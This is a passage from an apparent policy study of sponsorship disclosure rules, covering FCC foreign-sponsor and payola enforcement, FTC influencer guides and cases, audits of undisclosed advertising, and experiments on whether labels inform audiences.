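The historical objection, according to Notice & Comment, is that Congress wrote section 317(c) with payola in mind, where asking makes sense because a disc jockey knows whether he took money. Hidden sponsors of political programs were a separate problem, which the FCC had addressed in 1944 rules that Congress endorsed in another part of the 1960 law. It makes little sense to rely on the word of a front organisation whose purpose is to conceal a foreign government.

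This argument convincingly explains why Congress chose those words, but it is less convincing as a reading of the statute. A foreign government that leases airtime is paying for it, so the lease falls under the main disclosure duty, to which section 317(c) plainly applies. The commentary concedes that political programs can also fall under that duty, and in *Loveday* the court had applied the same clause to political advertising almost forty years earlier. Congress may well not have foreseen foreign front organisations, but a court that follows the text will usually leave that for Congress to fix.

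### The rule since 2024

The FCC responded by having the lessee do the searching. Under the version it adopted in June 2024, a station can sign a one-page form certifying that it has made the required inquiries and ask the lessee to certify its own status, or it can ask the lessee to look itself up in the two federal sources and send a screenshot. The commissioners voted 3–2 on party lines (Radio Ink, *FCC Sets New Deadline for Foreign Sponsorship Compliance*, 2025).

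The commission also extended the rule to paid public service announcements and advertisements on political issues. It exempted commercials for products and services, and candidates' own advertisements, which other laws already regulate.

The broadcasters sued again, and this time they lost. In *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit found the new approach consistent with the 2022 ruling because the station still deals only with its lessee. The court wrote that stations "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers". A station that asks has complied even if the lessee ignores the request or lies. The court also rejected a First Amendment challenge to the exemption for candidates.

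The opinion describes lobbying that recalls the industry's part in drafting the 1960 law. While the FCC's draft was still secret, the broadcasters' association wrote to the agency about its contents and lobbied for changes. The court inferred that one or more commissioners had leaked it. The exemption for candidates, which the association later attacked in court, seems to have come from that lobbying.

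The certification and screenshot requirements took effect, after two postponements, for leases signed or renewed from 7 June 2026. The FCC (2026) suspended them for issue advertisements and paid public service announcements for two years or until further notice, but a station that actually knows a foreign government supplied such an advertisement must still announce it. Wiley's client alert, *FCC Further Delays* (2026), gives the standard wording for the announcement, which names both the governmental entity and the country it represents. Stations must also put a copy of each announcement, with the program's name and air times, in their public files every quarter, according to the Colorado Broadcasters Association's *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming*. The FCC estimates that the paperwork takes about 348,000 hours and costs about $2 million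 a year.

The FCC justified the suspension partly on the ground that its records showed no foreign-sponsored advertisements of this kind. A year earlier, the broadcasters had used the same lack of evidence to argue that the rule was unnecessary. The court had answered that the FCC might be unable to detect such advertisements, and that it did not have to wait for a risk to materialise. The inquiries are unlikely to settle the matter, because a government that wants to stay hidden has good reason to answer no.

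### When the supplier lies

A duty to ask works when the person asked is honest or afraid of being caught. It alerts lessees who had never heard of the rule and stops stations from avoiding the subject. It may also deter some liars, because a signed denial is awkward to explain later. But it does very little against a determined liar, because the station can be punished for not asking but need not check the answer. The person who knows the truth may face prosecution under section 508, but only if someone else uncovers the payment.

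The search that the court struck down would have helped less than its defenders suggest, because the foreign agents' register lists only people who have registered. It would have exposed a lessee who registered with the Justice Department and lied to the station, but not one who hid from both. Finding such a lessee takes bank records, company files or an informant, and Bork thought no radio station could carry out that kind of investigation.

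AI identity disclosure avoids this problem in the simplest cases. The apartment complex that used Lisa already knew she was a machine. The problem returns when a message passes through someone who didn't produce it. A landlord might hire an outside leasing service without learning that software writes the replies, and a social network carries posts from millions of accounts it does not run. If lawmakers copied section 317(c) for these intermediaries, the landlord would comply by asking the service whether people wrote its messages. If the service falsely said yes, the landlord would still have complied, even though the tenant would still believe a person wrote the replies.

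## Enforcement cases against broadcasters and influencers

A station that asks its staff and suppliers about payments has usually met its duty even if they lie, so someone else has to expose any payment they hide. In most of the well-known cases since 2004, regulators started from a complaint or another agency's findings, and few cases began with an official noticing something on the air or online. The proof often came from the companies' own emails and contracts.

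### New York and the record companies

In October 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, subpoenaed the four major record companies, as Hirschman (2004) reported for the radio station KCRW. He wanted to know about their dealings with stations and with independent promoters, the middlemen the companies paid to get songs onto playlists. It was not yet clear whether he blamed the labels, the promoters or the stations, according to The Independent. He relied on New York laws similar to the federal law of 1960.

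All four companies settled within twenty months. Sony BMG agreed to pay $10 million in July 2005, and Warner followed with $5 million. Herzog reported in *Warner Music to Pay $5M in Payola Settlement* that Warner's money would fund music programs in New York State. Universal, the largest of the four, paid more than $12 million in 2006. EMI settled last, for $3.75 million in June 2006, according to Pollstar's *EMI Last To Settle* (2006).

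Much of the evidence was in the companies' email. The Los Angeles Times' *Universal Fined a Record to Settle Payola Claims* describes "price sheets" for airplay in particular markets. One Universal executive sent another a list of gifts that had bought airplay, including a laptop and concert tickets, and added, "Looks pretty awful when you put it all together." Spitzer also alleged that a Universal executive had forged a letter in which a radio employee near Rochester, whose name was misspelled, thanked the company for giving a listener an iPod.

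Universal also allegedly paid a firm $3,500 to call stations around the country and request a song by the rapper DMX. The order specified callers who sounded 18 to 24 years old. People at Universal argued that fake requests broke no law, and they may have been right. But the company was paying to make its promotion look like public demand, which supports the premise that speakers gain by hiding the source.

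CBS Radio required employees at three Rochester stations to report regularly on what they had received for adding songs to playlists, according to the New York Attorney General's *CBS Radio Settles Payola Allegations* (2006). A music director there also sold labels blocks of advertising time in which the stations played parts of a song to push it up the charts. This worked because the services that count radio plays cannot distinguish paid plays from others. CBS Radio paid $2 million to settle. The Rochester conduct dated from 1999 to 2003 and had gone on for years before anyone sent a subpoena.

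The investigators' reliance on documents also limited what they could charge. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that investigators had testimony that some hip-hop and rap stations solicited cash bribes, but left it out of the Universal settlement because they had no emails to support it. A Universal source replied that such emails would have turned up if there had been any bribery. Whether or not the bribery occurred, the settlements are better evidence of payments that companies documented than of undocumented cash payments.

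In 2007 the FCC settled with four radio groups for a total of $12.5 million: Entercom paid $4 million, Clear Channel $3.5 million, CBS Radio $3 million and Citadel $2 million. Next TV's *FCC Releases Payola Consent Decree* traces the FCC's investigation to Spitzer's earlier one in New York. Radio World reported that the money was officially a "voluntary contribution" to the Treasury. Paul Porter, who co-founded a media watchdog group, complained to Pollstar that the companies had not had to admit guilt. He expected playlists to stay much the same.

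### Sinclair's cancer stories, and a small station in Arkansas

In April 2016 the FCC received an anonymous complaint that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of television stations, was airing "compensated stories as news content". According to a summary by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, *FCC Proposes $13.3M Fine Against Sinclair Broadcast Group* (2018), the Huntsman Cancer Foundation had paid for a campaign about the Huntsman Cancer Institute, a hospital and research center in Salt Lake City. KUTV, Sinclair's station there, made 60- to 90-second segments that looked like ordinary news reports, along with half-hour programs, and sent them to other stations.

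In December 2017 the FCC proposed fining Sinclair $13,376,200 for 1,723 violations. Sinclair's own stations had aired 1,366 stories and programs with no sponsorship announcement and another 71 programs that did not clearly name the sponsor. Other stations had aired Sinclair's programming with no announcement 278 times and without clearly naming the sponsor eight times, because Sinclair had not told them about the payment. At the standard rate of $4,000 per violation the total came to $6,892,000, which the commission nearly doubled. Two commissioners dissented because they wanted a fine of more than $82 million, or at least $47,600 per violation, compared with about $7,800 under the majority's proposal.

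The FCC had used the same $4,000 rate in much smaller cases. It proposed a $44,000 fine for eleven promotional announcements that one station aired in 2009. The station's owner objected that the commission had applied the rate mechanically and asked to pay $4,000 in total. The commission issued its order in 2014. Sinclair had faced a proposed $36,000 fine for airing a 2004 election program on nine stations, according to TV Tech's *FCC finds Sonshine, Sinclair apparently liable for forfeiture*. Under this method, the penalty grows with the number of broadcasts, regardless of how many viewers were misled.

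Sinclair (2017) blamed "simple human error" and argued that no viewer had been harmed. A single error could have spread widely, since one station supplied all the others. But the foundation had paid partly for the resemblance to news, which made the missing announcement matter more.

The Huntsman Cancer Foundation paid no fine. Its president said the error was outside the foundation's control, according to Deseret News' *KUTV owner fined $13.4 million over Huntsman Cancer Foundation advertising* (2017). That fits the law, because the foundation had dealt openly with Sinclair, which then had the duty to tell viewers.

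In 2020, Sinclair admitted breaking the sponsorship rules, paid $48 million to settle the case and two other investigations, and accepted a four-year compliance plan, according to the FCC's *Commission Adopts Order and Enters into Consent Decree with Sinclair Broadcast Group*. About $13 million of that was for the sponsorship case, a record according to Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree*.

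Reynolds Media, which owns a low-power television station in Arkansas, settled much faster. In 2022 it offered political candidates a $1,500 advertising package that included a live interview on its daily news and public affairs show. It also charged companies $300 to have a spokesperson interviewed, according to the FCC order quoted in Hallmark Times (2022). (Eggerton's *FCC Fines LPTV Station for Ads Posing as News* gives the figure as $30.) The station did not tell viewers about any of these payments. The FCC received a complaint on 14 April and filed the settlement on 5 August. The station had advertised the package on a printed flyer, so there was little to dispute.

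Reynolds agreed to pay $60,000, in monthly instalments of $1,000. Broadcast Law Blog notes that the FCC would probably have asked for much more if the company could have afforded it. The blog contrasts this with a 2016 case in which Cumulus, a radio group, paid $540,000 over advertisements for a hydroelectric project. Those were clearly advertisements but, as in the Sink Man case, they did not give the sponsor's full name.

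### Free concerts in exchange for airplay

In January 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to the FCC that some stations were offering musicians more airplay if they played a free show, and hinting at less if they refused, a practice sometimes called "showola". A week later, the FCC issued an advisory to stations, *Covert Manipulation of Radio Airplay Based on Artist Participation in Promotions* (2025). It explains that musicians may play for free, but a station may not give them airplay in return without announcing the exchange.

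The advisory also sets a higher standard for stations that report what they play to the music charts. Having employees sign a promise not to take payola may not be enough to show reasonable diligence at these stations. The 2022 court ruling on foreign sponsors probably doesn't prevent this higher standard, since it limited whom a station must ask, and employees are among the people a station must still ask.

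The FCC then investigated iHeartMedia, the country's largest owner of radio stations, which had been part of the 2007 settlement under its earlier name, Clear Channel. The company told the FCC that musicians performed at its festivals for the exposure and that airplay was "simply not part of the equation". The investigation ended in July 2026 with the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026), a settlement with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Oxenford (2026) points out in *FCC Consent Decree With iHeart Discusses how Exchanging Airplay for Discounts* that the FCC did not identify conduct that broke a rule. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman who announced the settlement, had supported the Sinclair fine as a commissioner, calling it the largest of its kind in a statement the FCC published.

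For three years iHeart must tell every artist it invites that performing will not affect airplay, and tell those who perform how to report payola to the FCC. It must also run a hotline for employees. For its biggest events, and for all its concerts in ten cities, it must publish the performers' names on a website and mention the site on air. It must also state on the website that an artist's airplay may rise naturally around the time of the event. If iHeart increases an artist's airplay as part of a deal, the ordinary duty to announce the deal on air still applies.

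The most unusual part of the settlement requires iHeart to report which artists it invited to these events, whether they accepted, what it paid them, and how much airplay they got in the three months before and after performing. These figures will be hard to interpret, because an artist with a new record is likely to appear at festivals and get more airplay anyway. Comparing these artists with those who declined would help, and would also test Blackburn's claim that stations punish refusal. But the settlement defines the reporting period by the date of "the performance", so it is unclear whether iHeart must report airplay for artists who never performed.

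The FCC (2026) presented musicians as the main beneficiaries of the settlement, announcing it as a way to make sure "artists get a fair deal". The order itself also mentions the public's interest in knowing who is trying to persuade them.

### The FTC's Endorsement Guides

The FTC has no equivalent of section 317 for influencers. It relies on the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, and its Endorsement Guides explain how it applies that ban to product recommendations. The Guides themselves carry no penalties. The FTC revised them in 2023, for the first time in 14 years.

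The central test, in section 255.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), is whether the endorser has a material connection with the seller. A connection counts as unexpected even if only a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. Kirkland & Ellis' *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023) gives examples besides cash: a family or personal relationship, a free or discounted product, early access to a product, or the chance of winning a prize.

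The FTC's test is broader than the broadcast rule, which did not cover Dick Clark's stakes in record companies. Under the FTC's test, a host who recommended records from his own companies would have to disclose his stake in them.

A disclosure must also be "clear and conspicuous", which the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The disclosure must be spoken if the endorsement is spoken, and on screen if it is visual. On social media it must be unavoidable, so a notice that appears only when the viewer clicks "more" fails. National Law Review advises putting the disclosure close to the endorsement, and at the start of a video rather than the end. The broadcast rule sets fixed letter sizes, while the FTC's standard depends on what viewers notice and understand. This makes the FTC's standard harder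 for an advertiser to apply, but also harder to satisfy with a notice that nobody reads.

One misleading post can make three parties liable. The brand is responsible for what its endorsers fail to disclose, sometimes even when the endorser is not at fault. Endorsers are liable for statements they know or should know are deceptive. The 2023 revision of the FTC's Endorsement Guides applied the same standard to intermediaries, such as advertising agencies and public relations firms, for their part in creating or spreading deceptive endorsements. A broadcast sponsor, by contrast, has met its obligation once the station knows about the payment.

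The revision also widened the definition of "endorser" to include anyone who merely appears to be an individual. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) discusses comments that welcomed the change as a way to reach fabricated endorsers. Another commenter wanted the definition to mention virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with their own social media accounts. Perkins Coie's *FTC Finalizes Updated Guidance for Influencer and Consumer Review Programs* lists virtual influencers among the changes to the Guides' scope.

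If a cosmetics company pays for a virtual influencer's praise, the post must disclose that connection, as a human influencer's post must, which is a principal disclosure. The material connection test does not require the character to say that it isn't human, because being computer-generated is not a connection with the seller. But endorsements must also reflect the endorser's honest opinions or experience, according to eCFR's *General considerations*. A character that claims a lipstick lasted all day on her lips is describing an experience she never had, so the claim is false even if the post is labeled "paid partnership".

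### Influencer cases

In March 2015 the department store chain Lord & Taylor gave fifty fashion influencers the same paisley dress and paid them between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post photographs of themselves in it on Instagram over one weekend. Their contracts required them to tag the company and use the campaign's hashtag but did not require them to disclose that they were being paid. The company approved the posts in advance, and the posts reached 11.4 million people. The dress sold out. A year later the FTC settled with Lord & Taylor, which paid no fine but agreed to an order governing its future advertising. The agency did not charge any of the influencers.

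The FTC's first case against individual influencers came in September 2017. Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell had made popular videos of themselves gambling on CSGO Lotto, a website where players of the video game Counter-Strike bet decorative skins for their virtual weapons. They didn't say that they owned the site, and they had paid other influencers between $2,500 and $55,000 to promote it without requiring them to disclose the payments. Other YouTubers exposed the ownership in the summer of 2016. The two men settled with the FTC fourteen months later, again without a fine. The FCC had tried to cover this kind of undisclosed financial interest in 1961 before giving up.

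The FTC has also used warning letters. In April 2017 it wrote to more than 90 influencers and brands about Instagram posts, after petitions from the advocacy group Public Citizen and a review by its own staff. The letters explained that a person with a material connection to a brand should disclose it. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, because staff could see that a post praised a product without a disclosure but generally could not tell whether the influencer had been paid. That September the FTC sent a second warning to 21 of the influencers.

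A warning letter can also be a first step toward a lawsuit. The FTC warned Teami, a seller of "detox" teas, about disclosure in 2018 and sued it in 2020. Many of the celebrities promoting the teas had put their disclosures where Instagram users had to click "more" to see them. Teami paid $1 million, but the FTC had also accused it of making false health claims. The FTC sent warning letters to ten of the endorsers. It can rarely fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court barred it from recovering money the way it had in cases like this one.

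### Tip-offs, monitoring and the choice of target

The table compares the main cases. Since the records give different starting points, the last column says where each delay begins.

| Case | Source of detection | Party charged | Sanction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record companies, 2005–06 | State subpoenas; original prompt unclear | Payers | At least $30.75 million in total | 9 to 20 months from the subpoenas |
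| Radio groups, 2007 | New York's investigation | Speakers | $12.5 million in total | About 2½ years from New York's subpoenas |
| Lord & Taylor, 2016 | Not stated; the posts were public | Payer | Order, no fine | 1 year from the campaign |
| Instagram letters, 2017 | Petitions and staff review of posts | Speakers and payers | Warnings | Not known |
| CSGO Lotto, 2017 | Other YouTubers | Owners who were also the speakers | Order, no fine | 14 months from exposure |
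| Sinclair, 2020 | Anonymous complaint | Speaker | About $13 million of a $48 million settlement | About 4 years from the complaint |
| Teami, 2020 | Earlier FTC warning | Payer | $1 million, partly for health claims | About 2 years from the warning |
| Reynolds Media, 2022 | Complaint | Speaker | $60,000 | Under 4 months from the complaint |
| iHeartMedia, 2026 | Senator's letter | Speaker | Three years of reporting, no fine | 17 months from the letter |

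Only the Instagram letters clearly involved officials looking through ordinary posts, and even those followed outside petitions. The other cases mostly depended on someone who already knew or suspected something. They show why monitoring alone is weak against hidden payment. Chart services counted every play of a bought song, and FTC staff could read every Instagram post, but the plays and posts didn't reveal the deals behind them. The cases don't show that tip-offs work better than monitoring, because an agency that seldom monitors will bring few cases that way.

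Case records contain only violations that somebody caught, so they cannot be used to estimate how common violations are or how many a given method misses. Surveys that start from a sample of posts are better suited to this. The caught cases are also probably unusual, because they involve large companies, written records, or people who carelessly printed a flyer. A violation that involved none of these would be less likely to appear in the table.

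Bringing cases against the payer has practical advantages. Four record companies dealt with stations across the country, so their files exposed conduct that would otherwise have taken many separate investigations to find. Lord & Taylor wrote the contract that all fifty influencers followed, so one order against the company could change every future contract. The payer also often decides whether the audience will find out about the payment. New York's settlements with the record companies brought in more than twice as much as the FCC's settlements with the radio groups.

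Sometimes, though, the payer is the wrong party to penalize. The Huntsman foundation had hidden nothing from Sinclair, and fining it would have done little to make Sinclair's stations announce the next sponsor. In the arrangements Blackburn described, the payer is a musician who gives up a fee because a station controls the airplay. A musician who made such a deal with a program director and didn't report it to the station may have broken section 508. The FCC is asking musicians for evidence, but some of those who know the most would have to admit to a crime to provide it.

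## Measurements of how much paid promotion goes undisclosed

To estimate how many violations go uncaught, regulators and economists collect a sample of posts, decide which ones are advertisements, and check how many of those are adequately labelled. Their estimates of the undisclosed share range from 43 percent to 96 percent. Much of the gap comes from differences in whose posts they collected and how they identified advertisements.

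### Audits by regulators

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the advertising industry's code, did its first large count of undisclosed advertising over three weeks in September 2020. It assessed more than 24,000 Instagram Stories from 122 British influencers, according to the ASA's *Putting influencers on notice after monitoring sweep*. Only 35 percent of the advertisements were clearly labelled. Critics objected that the ASA had picked accounts that people had complained about, which would label a smaller share of their advertisements than average.

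The ASA's second count, *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), added a random sample of 212 Instagram and TikTok accounts with at least 50,000 followers. It examined 3,734 pieces of content that these accounts posted between July and October 2024. An AI model set aside 1,715 of them as unlikely to be advertising, and human reviewers judged that 769 of the rest probably were ads. Of these, 438 (57 percent) had adequate disclosure.

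The reviewers did not know who had been paid, so they looked for clues such as personal discount codes, links that earn the influencer a commission, a known relationship with the brand, or nothing but praise. They would have missed paid posts that had neither a label nor any of these clues, while labelled advertisements were easy to identify. The 57 percent figure is therefore probably too high. The ASA also gave influencers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, though it was strict about wording and rejected labels such as "gifted", "collab" and "partner".

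When the ASA rechecked the 122 accounts from 2020, it found adequate disclosure on 49 percent of their advertisements, up from 35 percent. It attributed the rise partly to its own enforcement. But staff had done the first count by hand, and the accounts now posted about a third as many Stories as before. Some accounts may also have drawn the original complaints during an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway. The ASA cautions against a like-for-like comparison.

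In the ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026), only 20 percent of 276 travel advertisements posted in November 2025 had adequate disclosure, 11 percent had an inadequate label and 69 percent had none. These figures look much worse than the ASA's earlier ones, but the ASA chose travel for its poor results in 2024 and selected the posts rather than sampling at random, so the difference doesn't show that compliance collapsed in a year.

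The European Commission's sweep, published in 2024, counted influencers instead of posts. Authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 576 influencers and found that 97 percent posted commercial content but only 20 percent systematically disclosed it, according to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*. That 20 percent can't be compared with the ASA's 57 percent, because an influencer who labels nine out of ten advertisements doesn't disclose systematically. If every influencer did this, 90 percent of advertisements would be labeled, but the sweep's compliance rate would be zero.

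The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation. They also found that 78 percent engaged in commercial activity but only 36 percent had registered as traders, which is how EU law classifies influencers who advertise regularly. Some of those who don't disclose may not think of themselves as running a business.

### Inferring payment from the wording of a post

The highest estimate comes from Twitter. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, collected the posts that mentioned any of 268 large brands between 2014 and 2021. About 773,000 carried a label such as #ad, and 100.7 million did not. To find the paid posts among the unlabeled ones, the economists trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into groups.

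Ideally the examples would have been unlabelled posts that somebody knew to be paid or unpaid, but no such collection exists. The economists built a substitute in four steps:

1. They used the labelled posts as examples of paid ones, assuming that hidden advertisements use similar language. Typical phrases were "use code" and "limited edition".
2. As examples of unpaid posts, they took unlabelled ones that contained a common conversational phrase, such as "last night", and none of the common sales phrases.
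3. They deleted all these phrases, so that the classifier had to learn from the remaining words.
4. They held back a fifth of the examples to test it.

In the test, the classifier recognised 89.2 percent of the paid posts and wrongly flagged 8.2 percent of the unpaid ones. When paid posts are rare, the wrongly flagged posts can outnumber the correctly flagged ones. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 unlabelled posts, or 2 percent, are paid. The classifier would catch 178 of them, but it would also flag about 804 of the 9,800 unpaid posts. Counting all 982 flagged posts as paid would give a share of 9.8 percent, nearly five times the true one.

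Ershov and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (9.8 − 8.2) ÷ (89.2 − 8.2), which gives the true share of 2 percent. The correction works only if the error rates from the test also hold for the posts being classified. If the classifier flagged 10 percent of unpaid posts instead of 8.2 percent, it would flag 1,158 posts in total and the formula would give 4.2 percent, more than double the true share.

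The formula also can't identify which flagged posts are paid. In the example, a regulator that wrote to everyone the classifier flagged would be wrong more than four times out of five. A classifier like this could help a regulator decide where to look, but the regulator would still need evidence of payment to bring a case.

On the real Twitter data, the classifier flagged 24 percent of the posts it sorted, and the correction lowered the share to 19.6 percent. That implies about 19 million undisclosed advertisements, or 96 percent of all sponsored posts.

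The true false-positive rate may well be higher than 8.2 percent. The economists chose unpaid examples that sounded conversational, but enthusiastic customers can also write posts that read like advertisements. They acknowledge that this choice would inflate the estimate of hidden advertisements. Even so, a much higher error rate could still leave most sponsored posts undisclosed, because so few posts were labelled. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20 percent of unpaid posts, the formula would still give about 5.6 million hidden advertisements, or 88 percent of the sponsored total. The estimate would reach zero only as the error rate approached 24 percent.

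Ershov and colleagues tested this differently, by training a second classifier on unpaid examples drawn at random from the unlabelled posts. Some of these were presumably hidden advertisements, which made the classifier less likely to flag posts. It put the undisclosed share at 82 percent, which they treat as a lower bound. A third version, which used ChatGPT to sort the examples, gave 97 percent. All three versions relied on the same text and none had any record of payments, so their agreement is only limited support for the estimates. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cautions that labelling posts accurately is not the same as detecting a breach of the law.

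Affiliate links give firmer evidence of paid promotion because the influencer earns a commission on sales. Ershov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mathur and others that found no disclosure on 93 percent of YouTube posts and 95 percent of Pinterest posts with such links. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 2 million YouTube videos posted between 2015 and 2024. The study used software to follow the links under each video through any redirects, which revealed many affiliate links that a search for recognizable affiliate web addresses would miss. Most videos with affiliate links did not meet the FTC's disclosure standard, though the software checked only written text and so missed spoken disclosures.

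These results make very high rates of non-disclosure believable without guesswork about wording. They don't contradict the ASA's 57 percent figure, because that figure describes British accounts with large followings, while the Twitter study included anyone who mentioned a brand, many of whom no regulator would notice.

### What happened when Germany tightened its rules

An audit shows how many people comply, but not whether a rule caused them to. In October 2016, Germany's state media authorities announced that existing advertising law applied to influencers and explained how to label paid posts. Fines followed in 2017. Spain did nothing similar, so *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) uses Spanish influencers as a comparison group. It measures how much more German posts changed than Spanish ones, assuming both would otherwise have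 changed by the same amount. The working paper (Ershov and Mitchell, 2021) matched about 600 Instagram influencers in each country by subject and popularity, and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before Germany's change.

About 5 percent of posts carried a disclosure label before the new regime, which raised that share by about nine percentage points. Sponsored content also increased, by 12 percent in the published version. The number of posts per influencer did not change, so advertisements seem to have replaced ordinary posts.

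Mitchell has also said, in Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, that the number of undisclosed advertisements went up. The working paper supports a narrower claim. The share of unlabelled posts that were probably sponsored rose by about two percentage points on most measures, but there were fewer unlabelled posts than before. Combining the two changes gives a rough count of hidden advertisements per hundred posts, which stayed level or fell slightly according to three of the paper's four classifiers and rose from about 13 to 16 according to the fourth. A German follower therefore probably came across about as many hidden advertisements as before.

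The estimates of sponsored content are also less reliable than the count of labels. The classifiers were trained to recognise advertisements using German posts labelled in 2018. By then German courts had disagreed about what needed a label, and one in Berlin had ruled that even some posts without a link to a brand could count as commercial. Cautious influencers may have labelled posts that nobody had paid for, which would have led the classifiers to mistake ordinary posts for advertisements. The four classifiers scored between 62 and 70 percent on a measure where guessing would score 50. A simpler method, searching for a fixed list of commercial words, showed a smaller rise, from about 45 percent of posts to 47.

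A rise has plausible explanations. Mitchell suggests that if each labelled advertisement attracts less attention, brands may have to run more of them. According to the working paper, labelling some advertisements could also make followers trust unlabelled posts more, which would make hidden advertising more rewarding. Mitchell would prefer to let brands opt in to disclosure rules, so that those with a reputation to protect could prove their honesty, but no country has tested this.

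Followers responded with fewer likes and comments. The working paper estimates a fall of 483 likes per post, compared with an average of 769 before the change. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, because the same method estimates a fall of 23 comments per post, compared with an average of only 17. A fall larger than the average is possible only because comments were growing quickly and the fall is measured against that growth. The number of followers did not change significantly, although the data on followers were patchy.

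*Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion from more than a million posts by 400 influencers in Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Sponsored posts got less engagement on average, but proper disclosure did not lower it further. Both findings can be true if German followers were reacting to the extra advertising rather than to the labels. Neither study can rule out that influencers chose to label their more obvious advertisements, which might have done badly anyway.

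Likes are a poor guide to what followers believed. People may ignore a post because they learned from the label that it was an advertisement, or because they could already tell and found it dull. Ershov and colleagues came closer to measuring belief by showing Twitter users sponsored posts with the disclosure hashtags removed. Of the respondents, 34 percent did not recognise the posts as sponsored, so labels could have given some people new information. But the respondents were looking for advertising, which people scrolling through Twitter usually aren't, and the survey did not test whether they would have noticed a label.

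American rules changed over the same years with much less effect. The FTC mostly sent warning letters and settled without fines, and the average brand's undisclosed share on Twitter fell only from 98 percent in 2014 to 94 percent in 2021. In late 2019 the FTC told influencers to put the disclosure at the start of a post. Only nine of the 268 brands, mostly older companies such as Best Buy and Disney, showed a clear shift and also began to disclose more often. The contrast with Germany suggests that fines matter more than guidance, although the two studies used different platforms and methods.

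### Platform labels

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube offer disclosure tools, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" label. The ASA recommends these tools, and they make notices more uniform. In the European sweep, 38 percent of influencers used their own wording instead of the platforms' labels, such as "collaboration", "partnership" or a thank-you to the brand.

Replacing vague labels can fix only a minority of failures, because most involve no label at all. Across the ASA's three samples in 2024, 82 percent of the inadequately disclosed advertisements had no label. If the same proportion held in the random sample, replacing every poor label with the platform's tool would have raised compliance from 57 percent to about 65 percent. In the travel audit, the same change would have raised it from 20 percent to 31 percent. Any further increase would have to come from influencers who currently disclose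 nothing, and these audits don't show whether an optional button gets them to start.

An automatic label seems more promising. When creators tag products through YouTube's shopping feature, YouTube adds the words "Earns commission" itself. Sun and colleagues found much higher compliance among videos with this feature, whereas FTC updates and guidance from affiliate companies were associated with only modest improvements. The size of the gap is weak evidence, because the researchers counted every "Earns commission" tag as a proper disclosure. Creators who join the shopping programme may also differ from those who don't. Still, a creator can't forget a label that YouTube adds, and YouTube can add it because it already knows about the commission.

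Platforms also hold information that would improve the audits. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) argues that measuring hidden advertising at scale requires data on influencers' accounts and activity, and that platforms' own flags for sponsored content could help. Twitter made access harder in early 2023, when it closed the research service that Ershov and colleagues had used. Even full access would not reveal every deal. If a hotel arranges outside Instagram to give an influencer a free week in return for a few posts, Instagram will know only if one of them declares it.

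## Experiments on whether sponsorship labels change what audiences believe

Counting labels shows how often influencers and brands disclose, but not whether anyone is better informed as a result. To test that, researchers randomly assign people to see the same article, post or program either with or without a label, then ask what they made of it. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only in whether their version had a label.

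Most of this work builds on Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). *Persuasion knowledge* is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how. People build it up over a lifetime and use it to decide how to respond. Someone who hears a stranger praise a play may buy a ticket, but the same praise sounds different once they learn that the stranger works for the theatre. A sponsorship label is supposed to produce that change, which takes four steps:

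1. The person notices the label.
2. They understand what it says.
3. They recognise the content as an attempt to persuade them.
4. They revise their opinion of the content, the speaker or the product.

A label can fail at any of these steps. Even if it succeeds through the third, people may not resist the persuasion they have recognised, just as someone can recognise an advertisement for a coat and still want the coat.

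### Most people miss the label

Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook newsfeed with a picture of the footballer David Beckham drinking Illy coffee. The post came from either Beckham or Illy, and some people's version had the word "Sponsored" under the poster's name. Of the 225 people who got this label, 133 (59 percent) did not recognise it when the researchers showed it to them again at the end. The feed contained only that post and a list of friends, so people scrolling through a real feed would probably miss the label more often.

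Participants also rated how far they agreed that the post was advertising, on a seven-point scale. Those who noticed the label averaged 6.10, those who missed it 5.34, and those who saw an unlabelled post about 5.52. The main analyses exclude everyone who missed the label, which produces a gap of almost 0.6 points. That is a fair estimate of the label's effect on people who notice it, but a regulator also needs to know its effect on everyone who is shown it. The two labelled groups combined averaged 5.65, only about 0.1 points above the unlabelled post.

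Leaving out people who didn't notice the label also weakens the random assignment, because those who notice labels may already be more alert to advertising. The researchers checked for this statistically and found no sign of it. But many experiments in this field report results only for people who remembered the label, and those results are weak evidence about the average viewer. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of labels was generally low.

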